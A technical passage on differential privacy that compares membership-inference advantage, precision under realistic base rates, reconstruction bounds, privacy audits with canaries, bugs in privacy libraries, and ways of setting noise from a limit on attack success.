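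An attacker who wants fewer false positives can be more selective. Against randomised response, this doesn't make the guesses any more reliable. The only evidence of membership is a "yes", so the attacker can only ignore some of the "yes" answers at random, which cuts both rates in the same proportion. Against the Gaussian count, the attacker can wait for an unusually high release:

| False positive rate | TPR ÷ FPR, randomised response | TPR ÷ FPR, Gaussian | Advantage of that Gaussian attack |
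|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | 2.24 | 2.24 | 38.3% |
| 1% | 2.24 | 9.2 | 8.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.24 | 18.3 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 2.24 | 33 | 0.32% |
| 0.001% | 2.24 | 55 | 0.05% |

The attack in the last row finds only about one member in 1,800. But if a record is equally likely beforehand to be in or out, the attack's "in" guesses are right 98% of the time, compared with 69% for randomised response. Kulynych and Honkela call the ratio in the middle columns the multiplicative advantage, and prefer it to the ordinary advantage because it is more robust when false positives are rare. Kulynych and colleagues warn that choosing the noise from a target advantage alone can strengthen such attacks.

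The same concern changed how researchers test attacks on trained models. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that average accuracy does not show whether an attack can confidently identify any members. They proposed reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, and most earlier attacks did poorly on that measure. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

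How much advantage leaves out depends on the noise. Kulynych and Honkela calculate the precision of the best attack, the share of its "in" guesses that are right, for an attacker who starts from even odds and finds 1% of members. Precision is 67% at μ = 0.25, 81% at μ = 0.5, 96% at μ = 1 and 99.9% at μ = 2. For the count with σ = 5, where μ = 0.2, the true positive rate is only 2.4 times the false positive rate, even at a false positive rate of 0.001%.

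### The odds before the release

Precision also depends on how common members are among the people the attacker considers. By Bayes' rule,

odds of membership after an "in" guess = starting odds × TPR/FPR.

With one member per thousand candidates, the starting odds are 1 to 999. A ratio of 18.3 raises them to 18.3 to 999, a probability of 1.8%. The table gives the probability that an "in" guess is right for three starting points:

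| Members among candidates | Randomised response | Gaussian, μ = 1, FPR 0.1% | Gaussian, μ = 1, FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.22% | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 67% | 86% |
| 1 in 2 | 69% | 95% | 98% |

If one candidate in a thousand is a member, an "in" guess is more likely right than wrong only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 999. For the Gaussian count with σ = 1, this requires a threshold so high that the attack finds about one member in five billion.

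Published attacks look much weaker when members make up a realistic share of the population. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated the precision of earlier attacks for a population in which 10% are members. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset kept a precision of at least 95%, which requires a true-positive rate at least 171 times the false-positive rate. At μ = 1, an attacker could reach that ratio only by identifying about four of every million members.

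Low starting odds protect people from an attacker who searches a large population with no other information. They give much less protection to someone the attacker already suspects, such as a colleague who was away for treatment at the right time. They also matter less if the attacker can easily check each guess. A group in which 1.8% are members is a poor basis for an accusation, but that share is 18 times higher than in the original population. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found few reliable guesses at realistic odds, but adds that moderate precision "may still provide targets for further investigation".

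The hospital controls the ratio but not the starting odds. De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, advises against restricting the range of starting probabilities in a privacy analysis, because what outsiders know about a person can change after the release.

The change in belief can be expressed as a ratio or as a difference. An increase from 0.1% to 1.8% multiplies the probability by 18 but adds only 1.7 percentage points, while an increase from 50% to 95% multiplies it by only 1.9 but adds 45 points. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) notes that specialists in disclosure control are probably most familiar with ratios, and reports an argument that differences may be more meaningful. The difference is the better guide for a patient who faces an attacker with a strong suspicion, because no release can more than double a probability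 that starts at 50%.

### A ratio with no upper limit

De Fondeville defines the maximum relative disclosure risk as the largest factor by which an "in" guess can multiply the probability of membership, over all starting probabilities and thresholds. It equals the highest TPR/FPR on the trade-off curve. If a mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the maximum is at most e^ε, and Laplace noise reaches that limit. For the Gaussian mechanism, the maximum is infinite however much noise the hospital adds.

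The difference comes from the tails of the noise. With Laplace noise, every release above 123 is equally strong evidence of membership, but with Gaussian noise the evidence grows stronger as the release rises.

An infinite maximum does not show how often strong evidence occurs. Sørensen and colleagues derive the exact probability that a Gaussian release changes the odds by more than a factor of e^ε in either direction. For a person who is in the data and the worst pair of datasets, it is

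Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) + Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

At μ = 1, the odds change by more than a factor of 10 in 3.8% of releases, by more than 100 in about one release in 50,000, and by more than 1,000 in about one in 14 billion. At μ = 0.2, the probability of a change greater than a factor of 10 is below 10⁻²⁹. The maximum change is infinite for both mechanisms, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

De Fondeville therefore suggests considering only false positive rates above some floor, such as 1% or, more cautiously, 0.1%. With a floor of 0.1%, the highest ratio is 18.3 at μ = 1 and 1.9 at μ = 0.2. These floors come from the conventions of statistical testing and may be too high for a large population. An attacker testing ten million candidates at a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 10,000 people, and so has good reason to use a much stricter threshold.

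### Catastrophic failure

With Gaussian noise, the attacker's belief can approach certainty but never reach it, because every output is possible whether or not the target's record is in the data. De Fondeville calls this failing gracefully. A mechanism fails catastrophically if some outputs are possible only when the target's record is in the data. An attacker who guesses "in" only on those outputs has a true positive rate above 0 and a false positive rate of 0.

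A mechanism can have a small membership-inference advantage and still expose some records in full. Dwork and colleagues rejected one such mechanism, which publishes each record with a small probability. If a hospital has 100,000 patients and the probability is 10⁻⁴, the advantage against any one patient is 0.01%, about 800 times smaller than for the noisy count with σ = 5. However, each run exposes ten patients on average.

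A small δ limits this kind of failure. Let S be the set of outputs that are impossible without the target's record. The definition of differential privacy then gives

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ,

whatever the value of ε. If the hospital in the example had to satisfy δ = 10⁻⁸, the chance that a run exposed anyone at all would be at most 0.1%.

For the Gaussian mechanism, δ marks one point on the privacy profile. It is not the probability of a catastrophic failure that exposes a record. Kulynych and colleagues point out that DP-SGD cannot fail catastrophically either.

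Some mechanisms can fail this way without an obvious lottery in their design. De Fondeville's example is an algorithm that releases an approximate median by picking a value from the dataset at random, favouring those near the true median. If it releases a hospital bill of £48,213 and only one person could have had that bill, that person is in the data. People whose values lie near the median are most at risk. Choosing from a fixed grid of values avoids the problem, and so does drawing a random number between two neighbouring values. Under the earlier assumptions, the SHRINE patient counts can also fail this way, when the returned count is 135.

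### Inferring attributes and reconstructing records

Often the attacker already knows that someone is in the data and wants to learn something else. Attribute inference means guessing one unknown fact, such as a diagnosis. Reconstruction means recovering a whole record, exactly or closely enough to do harm. Singling out means finding a description that fits the unknown record and no other in the dataset.

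Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, limit all three with the same curve. Their attacker knows every record but one and has a prior, a probability for each value the missing record might take. Let b be the baseline, the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the output, and let f be the trade-off curve. Then

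success ≤ 1 − f(b).

The proof turns any such attack into a membership test:

1. Take a possible record z. The attacker runs the attack on the output and guesses "in" if the answer is correct for z.
2. The true positive rate of this test is the attack's chance of success when z is the missing record. The false positive rate is the chance that the answer happens to fit z when z is not in the data. The trade-off curve gives TPR ≤ 1 − f(FPR).
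3. Average over all possible records, weighted by the prior. The curve 1 − f bends downwards, so the average success is at most 1 − f(average FPR).
4. If the missing record is not in the data, the output contains no information about it. The average false positive rate therefore cannot exceed b.

For a mechanism with μ = 1, the limits are:

| Baseline | Highest success | Gain in percentage points |
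|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 39% | 29 |
| 30.9% | 69.1% | 38.3 |
| 50% | 84% | 34 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 |

The largest possible gain is the membership advantage, 38.3%. In general, no attack of these three kinds can gain more over its baseline than the exact advantage. A low advantage therefore protects people even when their membership is public, as in a census.

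For the state-level counts of the 2020 US Census, the largest gain is therefore the 52 points calculated earlier. Kulynych and colleagues compare this with 73 points from an older method and more than 99 from the usual conversion from ε.

They also report that someone trying to infer a disease with a prevalence of one in 10,000 would gain less than 0.001 points, but the curve does not support this figure. With continuous Gaussian noise, these counts would have μ = √2, and an attacker's success could rise from a baseline of one in 10,000 to 1.06%, a gain of about one point. If success instead means correctly saying whether a person has the disease, always answering "no" is right 99.99% of the time, so no attack can gain more than 0.01 points. That gain would be tiny even if the few people with the disease had little protection. At the same μ, a test that wrongly flags one healthy person in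 a thousand could detect up to 4.7% of people with the disease.

The choice of baseline therefore strongly affects the result. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer by assuming an attacker who knows too little. They contrast a "marketer", who guesses a patient's HIV status from its prevalence, with a "journalist", who has looked up the patient's demographic details. If no baseline is clearly justified, the exact advantage is the safe limit.

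Kulynych and colleagues left open whether an attack can reach the limit 1 − f(b) in a non-trivial case. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that it can, for baselines arbitrarily close to any given value. The attacker in that paper questions a language model about a secret in its training data and then submits a list of guesses.

For example, suppose the secret is a random six-digit number and the attacker may submit 1,000 guesses, so the baseline success rate is 0.1%. If the developer reports only ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is 99.97%. If the training is also known to satisfy μ-GDP with μ = 1.67, the value for a Gaussian mechanism with that ε and δ, the limit falls to 7.7%. For a random nine-digit number, the two limits are 0.3% and 0.1%. A secret that is hard enough to guess is safe under either analysis, and the exact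 curve matters most for secrets of moderate difficulty.

### What the attacker knew already

The bound on reconstruction was developed from reconstruction robustness, which is the attacker's probability of success. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy with Applications to Noise Calibration* that this measure can both underestimate and overestimate the risk.

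The underestimate arises because the proofs assume the attacker knows nothing specific about the target. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues trained a model with DP-SGD on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The attacker knew 999 of them and had to identify the remaining one from eight equally likely candidates. When the attacker also knew which digit the image showed, the success rate exceeded the theoretical limit for a baseline of 1/8.

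The limit failed because the baseline was too low for that attacker. If knowing the digit narrows eight candidates to two, the attacker is right half the time without seeing the model. At μ = 1, raising the baseline from 1/8 to 1/2 raises the limit from 44% to 84%. Che and colleagues calculate the baseline from everything the attacker knows. The bound then holds in theory, but an organisation seldom knows what every attacker knows.

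The overestimate arises because an attack can have a high success rate without using the release. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested an attack that predicts a person's race or ethnicity from their other attributes and does not use the mechanism's output. Reconstruction robustness still gave a risk of 0.81 for a set of census records and 0.73 for a set of Texas hospital records.

Their alternative, reconstruction advantage, compares two success rates for the same attack. One is its success when the target's record is in the data. The other is its success against the same target when an independently drawn record takes that place. For the attack that ignored the output, the difference was 0. Whatever the attacker knows about the target,

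reconstruction advantage ≤ TV · (1 − κ),

where TV is the exact advantage for replacing one record and κ is the probability that two independently drawn records are identical.

If the mechanism and the prior are both known, the exact reconstruction advantage can be far below the limit 1 − f(b). Suppose a hospital releases the sum of its patients' pain scores, which run from 0 to 10, with σ = 10. The sensitivity is 10, so μ = 1. An attacker knows every score but one, which is equally likely to be any of the 11 values. The formula that Guerra-Balboa and colleagues derive for this case gives a reconstruction advantage of 3.6%. The best attacker names the score correctly 12.7% of the time, compared with 9.1% by chance. The limit is 37% because it must also hold for sets of candidate records that are much easier to tell apart than neighbouring pain scores.

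Reconstruction advantage corrects for what the attacker already knew, but it is an average over outputs, so a mechanism that publishes each record with probability 10⁻⁴ has a reconstruction advantage of at most 0.01%. Reconstruction advantage is also an average over people, which matters when the sensitive fact is rare. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, two randomly chosen people have the same disease status 99.98% of the time. Even a mechanism that published everyone's disease status would have a reconstruction advantage of only 0.02%.

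## Attacks on real data and the assumptions behind the exact figure

At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the generic bound on advantage is 99.9% and the exact figure for a Gaussian mechanism is 60%. Attacks on real models usually achieve well below 60%. The gap between their results and the exact figure comes from the attacker and the data, so a better calculation cannot close it. Real attackers know less than the strong adversary assumed in the exact calculation and rarely see the intermediate steps of training, and many records change the model by less than the clipping limit allows.

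The real risk can be higher than the exact figure if the assumptions behind it fail, such as when records are correlated or the software adds less noise than its documentation states.

### How much one record changes the model

In 2021, Bernau and colleagues programmed a strong adversary and ran it against small neural networks trained on 100 images of handwritten digits, 1,000 shopping histories or 1,000 census records. Training took 30 steps, and every step used all the records, so random sampling gave no protection. The researchers picked a target record that differed as much as possible from the others. The adversary saw every noisy gradient, then chose the likelier of two datasets that differed only in the target record.

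They set the noise in two ways, both for ε = 2.2. One used the clipping limit C, or 2C when one record replaced another. The other used the change that the target record actually made to the gradient at each step. The table gives the attacker's advantage over 1,000 repetitions:

| | Digits | Shopping | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 28% | 23% | 23% |
| Record added, noise set from the clipping limit | 27% | 24% | 18% |
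| Record added, noise set from the actual change | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Record replaced, noise set from the clipping limit | 18% | 10% | 13% |
| Record replaced, noise set from the actual change | 24% | 25% | 17% |

With 1,000 repetitions, each measured advantage has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the values slightly above the limit do not contradict it.

When the datasets differed by an added record, the attacker reached the limit on the digits and the shopping data. The target's gradient was usually longer than C, so clipping shortened it to exactly C. Only the census gradients were shorter than C. Setting C below the usual gradient length therefore removes most of this part of the gap.

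Under replacement, by contrast, the maximum change of 2C requires two gradients that point in opposite directions. On the shopping data, an advantage of 10% corresponds to a change of only about 43% of that maximum.

Setting the noise from the actual change gives a more accurate model but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the dataset used and its neighbours, and the amount of noise depends on private data. The method for finding the most exposed record is also a heuristic that assumes similar records have similar gradients.

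Bernau and colleagues also tested Yeom and colleagues' weaker attacker, which uses only the trained model's error on the target record. It did much worse than the strong adversary on all three datasets.

### Audits with chosen records

A privacy audit runs an attack many times and converts its error rates into a lower bound on ε. If the bound exceeds the developer's claimed ε, the claim is probably false. Auditors usually insert their own record, called a canary, and test whether they can detect it.

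Audits by Nasr and colleagues in 2021 and 2023 came close to the theoretical limit. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did this by letting the attacker choose the canary's gradient directly. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci) notes that one of the audits used an empty dataset. These conditions are artificial, but the results show that the strong adversary can nearly reach the limit, so no better proof could lower it much for that attacker.

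Hiding the intermediate steps does not reliably prevent such attacks. Modi and colleagues cite two later audits that came almost as close using only the final model. In one of them, the auditors planted an ordinary input image, but they also chose the model's starting weights to suit the attack.

Modi and colleagues' own experiments are closer to normal practice. They trained image classifiers from standard starting weights with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For each audit they trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without, then tried to tell them apart from the final model's error on the canary. The lower bounds on ε were:

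| Canary | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 2.93 |

Modi and colleagues used a Gaussian curve to calculate these values. On such a curve, ε = 0.47 corresponds to an advantage of about 5% and ε = 3.46 to about 32%. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 10 has an exact advantage of 68%.

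Another attack may find leakage that an audit missed. Modi and colleagues also tested a defence that removes the training examples with the largest gradients, up to about 10% of the data. They proved that the defence preserves the original ε guarantee, and most of their audits with it found almost no leakage. They then planted two groups of canaries whose gradients cancelled each other out. The defence removed one group and exposed the other, raising the lower bound from 4.43 without the defence to 27.26 with it. Both bounds are for detecting a whole group, so they can exceed the ε of 10 that protects one record. The attack required direct control of gradients, and attempts to reproduce it with ordinary inputs failed.

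### Judging an audit by one pair or by a curve

The same attack can produce very different lower bounds on ε, depending on how the auditor interprets its error rates. Suppose an attacker makes no mistakes in 200 runs with the canary and 200 without. At 95% confidence for each, the true error rates could still be as high as 1.5%.

If the auditor uses only the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy, ε must be at least

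ln((1 − 0.015 − δ)/0.015), or about 4.2.

So 200 runs of each kind cannot disprove a claim of ε = 8 in this way, however badly the mechanism leaks. If the auditor instead assumes a Gaussian trade-off curve, false positive and false negative rates of 1.5% each imply a μ of about 4.35, which gives an ε of about 27 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian assumption lets the auditor use these error rates to infer how the mechanism behaves at false positive rates too low for 200 runs to measure.

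In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in audits that need only one training run. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a claimed ε of 8 and included only some of their 5,000 canaries in the training. At each of 2,500 steps, the auditor measured how far the noisy gradient pointed in each canary's direction, then added up each canary's measurements.

A method that Steinke and colleagues published in 2023 turns these scores into guesses and compares the number of correct guesses with what one pair of ε and δ permits. A 2025 method by Mahloujifar and colleagues compares the guesses with a whole trade-off curve. Agrawal and colleagues skip the guesses and fit two normal distributions to the scores. The last column below converts each ε to an advantage on a Gaussian curve:

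| How the auditor judges the scores | Lower bound on ε | Corresponding advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses against one (ε, δ) pair | 3.3 | 31% |
| Guesses against a trade-off curve | 4.7 | 40% |
| Two fitted normal distributions | 6.7 | 52% |
| Claimed guarantee | 8 | 60% |

The training settings explain why the third method comes so close. Each step included a given canary with probability 0.0819, so a canary added an average of about 205 clipping lengths to its total score. The noise in that score had a standard deviation of about 131 clipping lengths. The score distributions with and without the canary were therefore about 1.56 standard deviations apart, which gives an advantage of about 56%.

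A Gaussian fit is reliable only if the true curve is close to Gaussian. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the error in their setting is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, far below δ, because each score sums 2,500 small contributions. Modi and colleagues give two simple cases where the assumption fails. In one, a single step uses the record half the time. In the other, the mechanism runs two steps but releases only the second result. The usual central-limit argument assumes that the attacker sees every step, so it does not justify assuming a Gaussian curve when an audit uses only the final model.

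In the researchers' own results, the lower bound on ε depended heavily on the choice of method. For a blank image planted among the handwritten digits, with a claimed ε of 10, the Gaussian method gave a lower bound of 3.71 and the single-pair method gave 1.07. In both cases, the researchers chose the attack's threshold using the same models they used to measure its success. When they set aside half the models for choosing the threshold, the bounds fell to 1.58 and 0.18.

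Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results makes an attack look stronger than it is. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* recalculated earlier audits and found that, without a correction, their lower bounds exceeded the proven ε up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. Faulty statistics may therefore partly explain why some audits appear close to the theoretical limit.

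### Guarantees against weaker attackers

Lowy and colleagues define practical membership privacy (PMP), a formal guarantee that relies on the attacker's limited knowledge. The attacker knows a list of 2n people and that a random half of them are in the dataset, but not which half. PMP limits the same kind of probability ratio as differential privacy, but averages over all the possible halves.

Every mechanism that satisfies ε-differential privacy also satisfies ε-PMP, and its PMP parameter can be much smaller than ε. Lowy and colleagues give an example for the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list and favours those that fit the data well. For certain populations, it has a PMP parameter of only 0.1 when ε = 7.5, so the attacker is right at most 52.5% of the time, an advantage of 5%. In simulations, the benefit shrank as the data became more spread out, because outliers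 are easier to detect.

The protection can disappear if the attacker knows more than the definition assumes. Suppose 100 of 200 patients have a diagnosis. A study enrols a random half of the 200 and publishes the number of participants with the diagnosis, adding no noise. An outsider knows which patients have the diagnosis and wants to find out whether a particular one of them took part.

If the published number is 54, then 54 of the 100 patients with the diagnosis took part, so the probability for this patient is 54%. The number is almost always between 40 and 60, and the outsider's advantage is only about 6%. But someone who knows the other 99 participants can subtract their diagnoses from the total and be certain. If the study publishes one count just before the patient joins and another just after, anyone who knows when the patient joined can subtract the first count from the second and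 also be certain.

Lowy and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness. They construct an algorithm that does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, even though its PMP parameter of ln 2 limits the attacker to 67% accuracy.

Leemann and colleagues define a similar guarantee, Gaussian membership inference privacy, using a trade-off curve. Their attacker knows the population the records come from but not the records themselves, and cannot add records to the training data. The target is also drawn at random from that population. Under these conditions, other people's records act as noise, and they prove that even ordinary training, with no added noise, gives some protection.

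They recommend this guarantee where outsiders cannot tamper with the data, as in a hospital where only trusted staff handle the records. It is less suitable for a public service where an attacker can open accounts and submit records. The error rates are averages over randomly drawn targets, so the guarantee does not limit the risk to one patient with a very unusual record.

### Correlated records

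An attacker who knows less than the strong adversary can sometimes have a higher advantage than the exact figure. Suppose the hospital publishes its count with σ = 5, for which the exact advantage is 8%. An outsider wants to know whether a patient from a household of five is in the count, and knows that an infectious disease affected either all five or none of them. If the patient is in the count, so are the other four. The outsider has to distinguish two counts that differ by 5 instead of 1, which gives μ = 5/5 = 1 and an advantage of 38%.

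The strong adversary gains nothing from the household link, because it already knows the other four records. As Bernau and colleagues state, the proof that a limit on the strong adversary also covers every weaker attacker assumes independent records. Humphries and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that dependence between training records can make membership inference much more successful.

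The hospital's differential privacy guarantee still holds in this example, because withdrawing the patient's record would change the true count by only 1. The outsider could still learn about the patient from the rest of the household. The exact figure correctly measures what the patient's own record reveals, but it understates what the outsider can infer from the release. To cover the whole household, the hospital would have to set Δ to 5 and add five times as much noise for the same advantage.

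### Errors in privacy software

The exact figure applies to the documented mechanism, but the code may implement a different one. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the promised guarantees. The libraries included the widely used Diffprivlib and Opacus, which trains neural networks. Some errors understated the sensitivity, while others let private data influence parts of the program that were supposed to be independent of it.

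Their test avoids the large number of runs that an ordinary audit needs:

1. Run the program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise.
2. Run it again on a neighbouring dataset, but replace the output of each noisy step with the recorded one.
3. Check the parts of the program that should depend only on those outputs. If anything there differs between the runs, private data has leaked into it.
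4. Compare the inputs to each noisy step. If they differ by more than the stated sensitivity, the program adds too little noise.

An error in the sensitivity Δ changes the advantage. If a hospital's program is written for Δ = 1 and uses σ = 1, but one patient can add 2 to the count, then μ is 2 instead of 1. The advantage is 68%, but the hospital would report 38%.

Agrawal and colleagues introduced three such errors into DP-SGD on purpose, each with a claimed ε of 8:

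| Error | True ε | Lower bound, one (ε, δ) pair | Lower bound, Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 16.2 |

The Gaussian fit exposed all three errors, while the single-pair method exposed none. The first error is severe because, on a Gaussian curve, raising ε from 8 to 22 raises the advantage from 60% to about 94%. An audit that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct, especially if it relies on a single pair.

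### Shuffled data

The published guarantee can also be wrong if the accountant assumes Poisson sampling but the training code shuffles the data and uses each batch once per pass. Modi and colleagues say this mismatch is common, with the sampling rate set to the batch size divided by the number of records.

The difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling is easiest to see with very little noise. In one pass of 100 steps, Poisson sampling at a rate of 1% has a 37% chance of never using the target record, in which case the output reveals nothing about it. The advantage therefore cannot exceed 63%, however small the noise. Shuffling uses the record in exactly one step. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 clipping lengths and only the target's gradient affects the relevant coordinate. An attacker who guesses "in" if any of the 100 outputs is more than 3.4 standard deviations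 above zero then has an advantage of about 91%.

With more noise, the results for this simple model of shuffling move closer together. But real shuffled batches also have a fixed size. Fixing the batch size raised ε sharply in the earlier comparison by Lebeda and colleagues, although that comparison does not give the ε for shuffling.

Audits have not settled how large the excess risk is in practice. Modi and colleagues compared shuffling with Poisson sampling on handwritten digits at a nominal ε of 10. The single-pair audit gave a higher lower bound for shuffling than for Poisson sampling (1.37 against 1.07), but the Gaussian audit with half the models set aside gave a lower one (0.62 against 1.58). Each audit used only 400 models, so these differences could easily be due to chance. A developer can avoid the problem by using Poisson sampling in the training code, or an accountant designed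 for the batches the code actually produces.

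## Setting the noise from a limit on attack success

An organisation planning a release often has to decide how much attack success it can accept and then find the σ that keeps attack success below that limit. The generic bound and the exact advantage give very different values of σ.

### Two routes from a limit to σ

Kulynych and colleagues compare two procedures. Standard calibration goes through ε:

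1. Put the limit on advantage into the generic bound, with a small fixed δ, and solve for ε.
2. Find the least noise at which the mechanism satisfies that ε and δ.

Direct calibration leaves ε out:

1. Pick a trial σ and calculate the mechanism's exact advantage.
2. Raise σ if the advantage is above the limit, and lower it if the advantage is below.
3. Repeat until σ is as small as the limit allows.

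Suppose the hospital wants an advantage of at most 10%, so that an attacker who starts from even odds guesses correctly at most 55% of the time. It uses δ = 10⁻⁵. The standard route works as follows:

1. Setting (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) equal to 0.1 gives e^ε = (1.1 − 2δ)/0.9 = 1.2222, so ε = 0.20.
2. Balle and Wang's exact condition then requires σ = 16.3Δ. At that value its two terms are 6.17 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.07 × 10⁻⁴, and the difference is 10⁻⁵.

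The direct route needs no search for a single Gaussian release. Setting 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 equal to 0.1 gives Φ(μ/2) = 0.55, so μ = 0.251 and σ = Δ/μ = 3.98Δ. For any limit η on the advantage,

σ = Δ / (2Φ⁻¹((1 + η)/2)).

Both values of σ keep the advantage within 10%, but the standard σ is four times the direct σ. The hospital's true count is 123, and 95% of its releases would fall within 32 of that count with the standard σ and within 8 with the direct σ.

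The table repeats the calculation for other limits, all with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Limit on advantage | Standard ε | Standard σ | Actual advantage at the standard σ | Direct σ | ε at the direct σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 30.7Δ | 1.3% | 8.0Δ | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 16.3Δ | 2.5% | 4.0Δ | 0.93 |
| 25% | 0.51 | 6.9Δ | 5.8% | 1.6Δ | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 3.4Δ | 11.6% | 0.74Δ | 6.2 |

The standard route always adds more noise than the limit requires, and holds the actual advantage to about a quarter of the limit. The σ it gives also depends on δ, which is unrelated to the limit. If the hospital used δ = 10⁻⁹ instead, the standard σ for a 10% limit would rise from 16Δ to about 26Δ, while the direct σ would stay at 4Δ.

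### Less noise in model training

For DP-SGD, the direct route requires a search over σ, using an accountant to compute the exact advantage at each trial value. An accountant that reports only ε and δ is enough, because the exact advantage is the smallest δ at ε = 0. For a 10% limit on advantage, the organisation looks for the smallest σ that satisfies ε = 0 with δ = 0.1.

In 2024, Kulynych and colleagues compared setting the noise directly from a limit on attack advantage with setting it through a generic differential privacy bound. They used 10,000 steps of DP-SGD with a sampling rate of 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For advantage limits between 1% and 25%, the direct method needed up to 3.5 times less noise.

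That figure is a maximum, and the saving shrinks as the limit loosens. Under the central-limit approximation for μ, the saving is roughly 3.4 times for a 2% limit, 2.5 times for 10% and 1.8 times for 25%. In this approximation μ depends on e^(1/σ²), which rises steeply once σ falls below 1, so a small cut in the noise then uses up a large part of the permitted risk.

### What the extra noise was protecting

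Kulynych and colleagues say that direct calibration adds less noise at the same level of risk. Both methods guarantee the same limit on risk, but the actual risk is higher with direct calibration. With a 50% limit, switching from standard to direct calibration raises the best attacker's actual advantage from 11.6% to 50%. The extra noise in standard calibration protected people more than the limit required.

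Kulynych and colleagues quantify their warning about attacks that make few false positives. Their Proposition 3.3 takes a limit η on the advantage and a false positive rate α below (1 − η)/2. It states that for some mechanism, moving from standard to direct calibration raises the attacker's true positive rate by at least

η − δ − 2αη/(1 − η).

For a 50% limit and a false positive rate of 10%, this is 0.5 − 0.2, or 30 percentage points. The proof uses the leaking version of randomised response:

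- Under standard calibration, e^ε is 3, so at a false positive rate of 10% the true positive rate is at most 30%.
- Direct calibration requires only that the advantage stay within 50%. A mechanism meets that limit if it reveals the truth half the time and otherwise gives an answer unrelated to the data. The attacker guesses "in" whenever the mechanism reveals that the record is in, and also on a fifth of the unrelated answers. The false positive rate is ½ × ⅕ = 10%, and the true positive rate is 50% + 10% = 60%.

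This is a worst-case construction, and it depends on a mechanism that can fail catastrophically, which Gaussian noise cannot do. Kulynych and colleagues add that the increase is less drastic for the Gaussian mechanism. Whether that is true depends on the comparison. The table shows true positive rates for a 50% limit and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| False positive rate | Allowed by the standard ε and δ | Gaussian, standard σ | Gaussian, direct σ |
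|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.26% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 16% |
| 10% | 30% | 16% | 53% |
| 25% | 75% | 35% | 75% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the directly calibrated Gaussian mechanism allows a true positive rate of 53%. This is 23 points more than the standard ε and δ would have allowed, so the written guarantee weakens by less than 30 points. But the patients lose 37 points of protection, because a hospital using standard calibration would have released a Gaussian count on which the best attack reached only 16%.

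The relative increase is largest at the lowest false positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker finds 4.1% of members instead of 0.26%, about 16 times as many.

The choice of calibration method matters much less when the limit is strict. With a 10% limit, direct calibration raises the attack's true positive rate from 11% to 15% at a false positive rate of 10%, and from 1.2% to 1.9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

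### Limiting true positives at a chosen false positive rate

Kulynych and colleagues recommend a different target. The organisation picks a low false positive rate and limits the true positive rate there. For the Gaussian mechanism, the highest true positive rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ). Setting this equal to the limit and solving for μ gives

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR limit) − Φ⁻¹(FPR), and σ = Δ/μ.

Suppose the hospital wants to ensure that an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% finds at most 5% of members. Then μ = −1.645 + 2.326 = 0.68, and σ = 1.47Δ.

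The standard way to meet the same target uses the bound TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. This gives e^ε = (0.05 − δ)/0.01, or about 5, so ε = 1.61. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the hospital would need σ = 2.42Δ, which is 1.65 times the direct value. The direct method reduces the noise by less here than it does for a limit on advantage, because ε and δ approximate the Gaussian curve better at low false positive rates.

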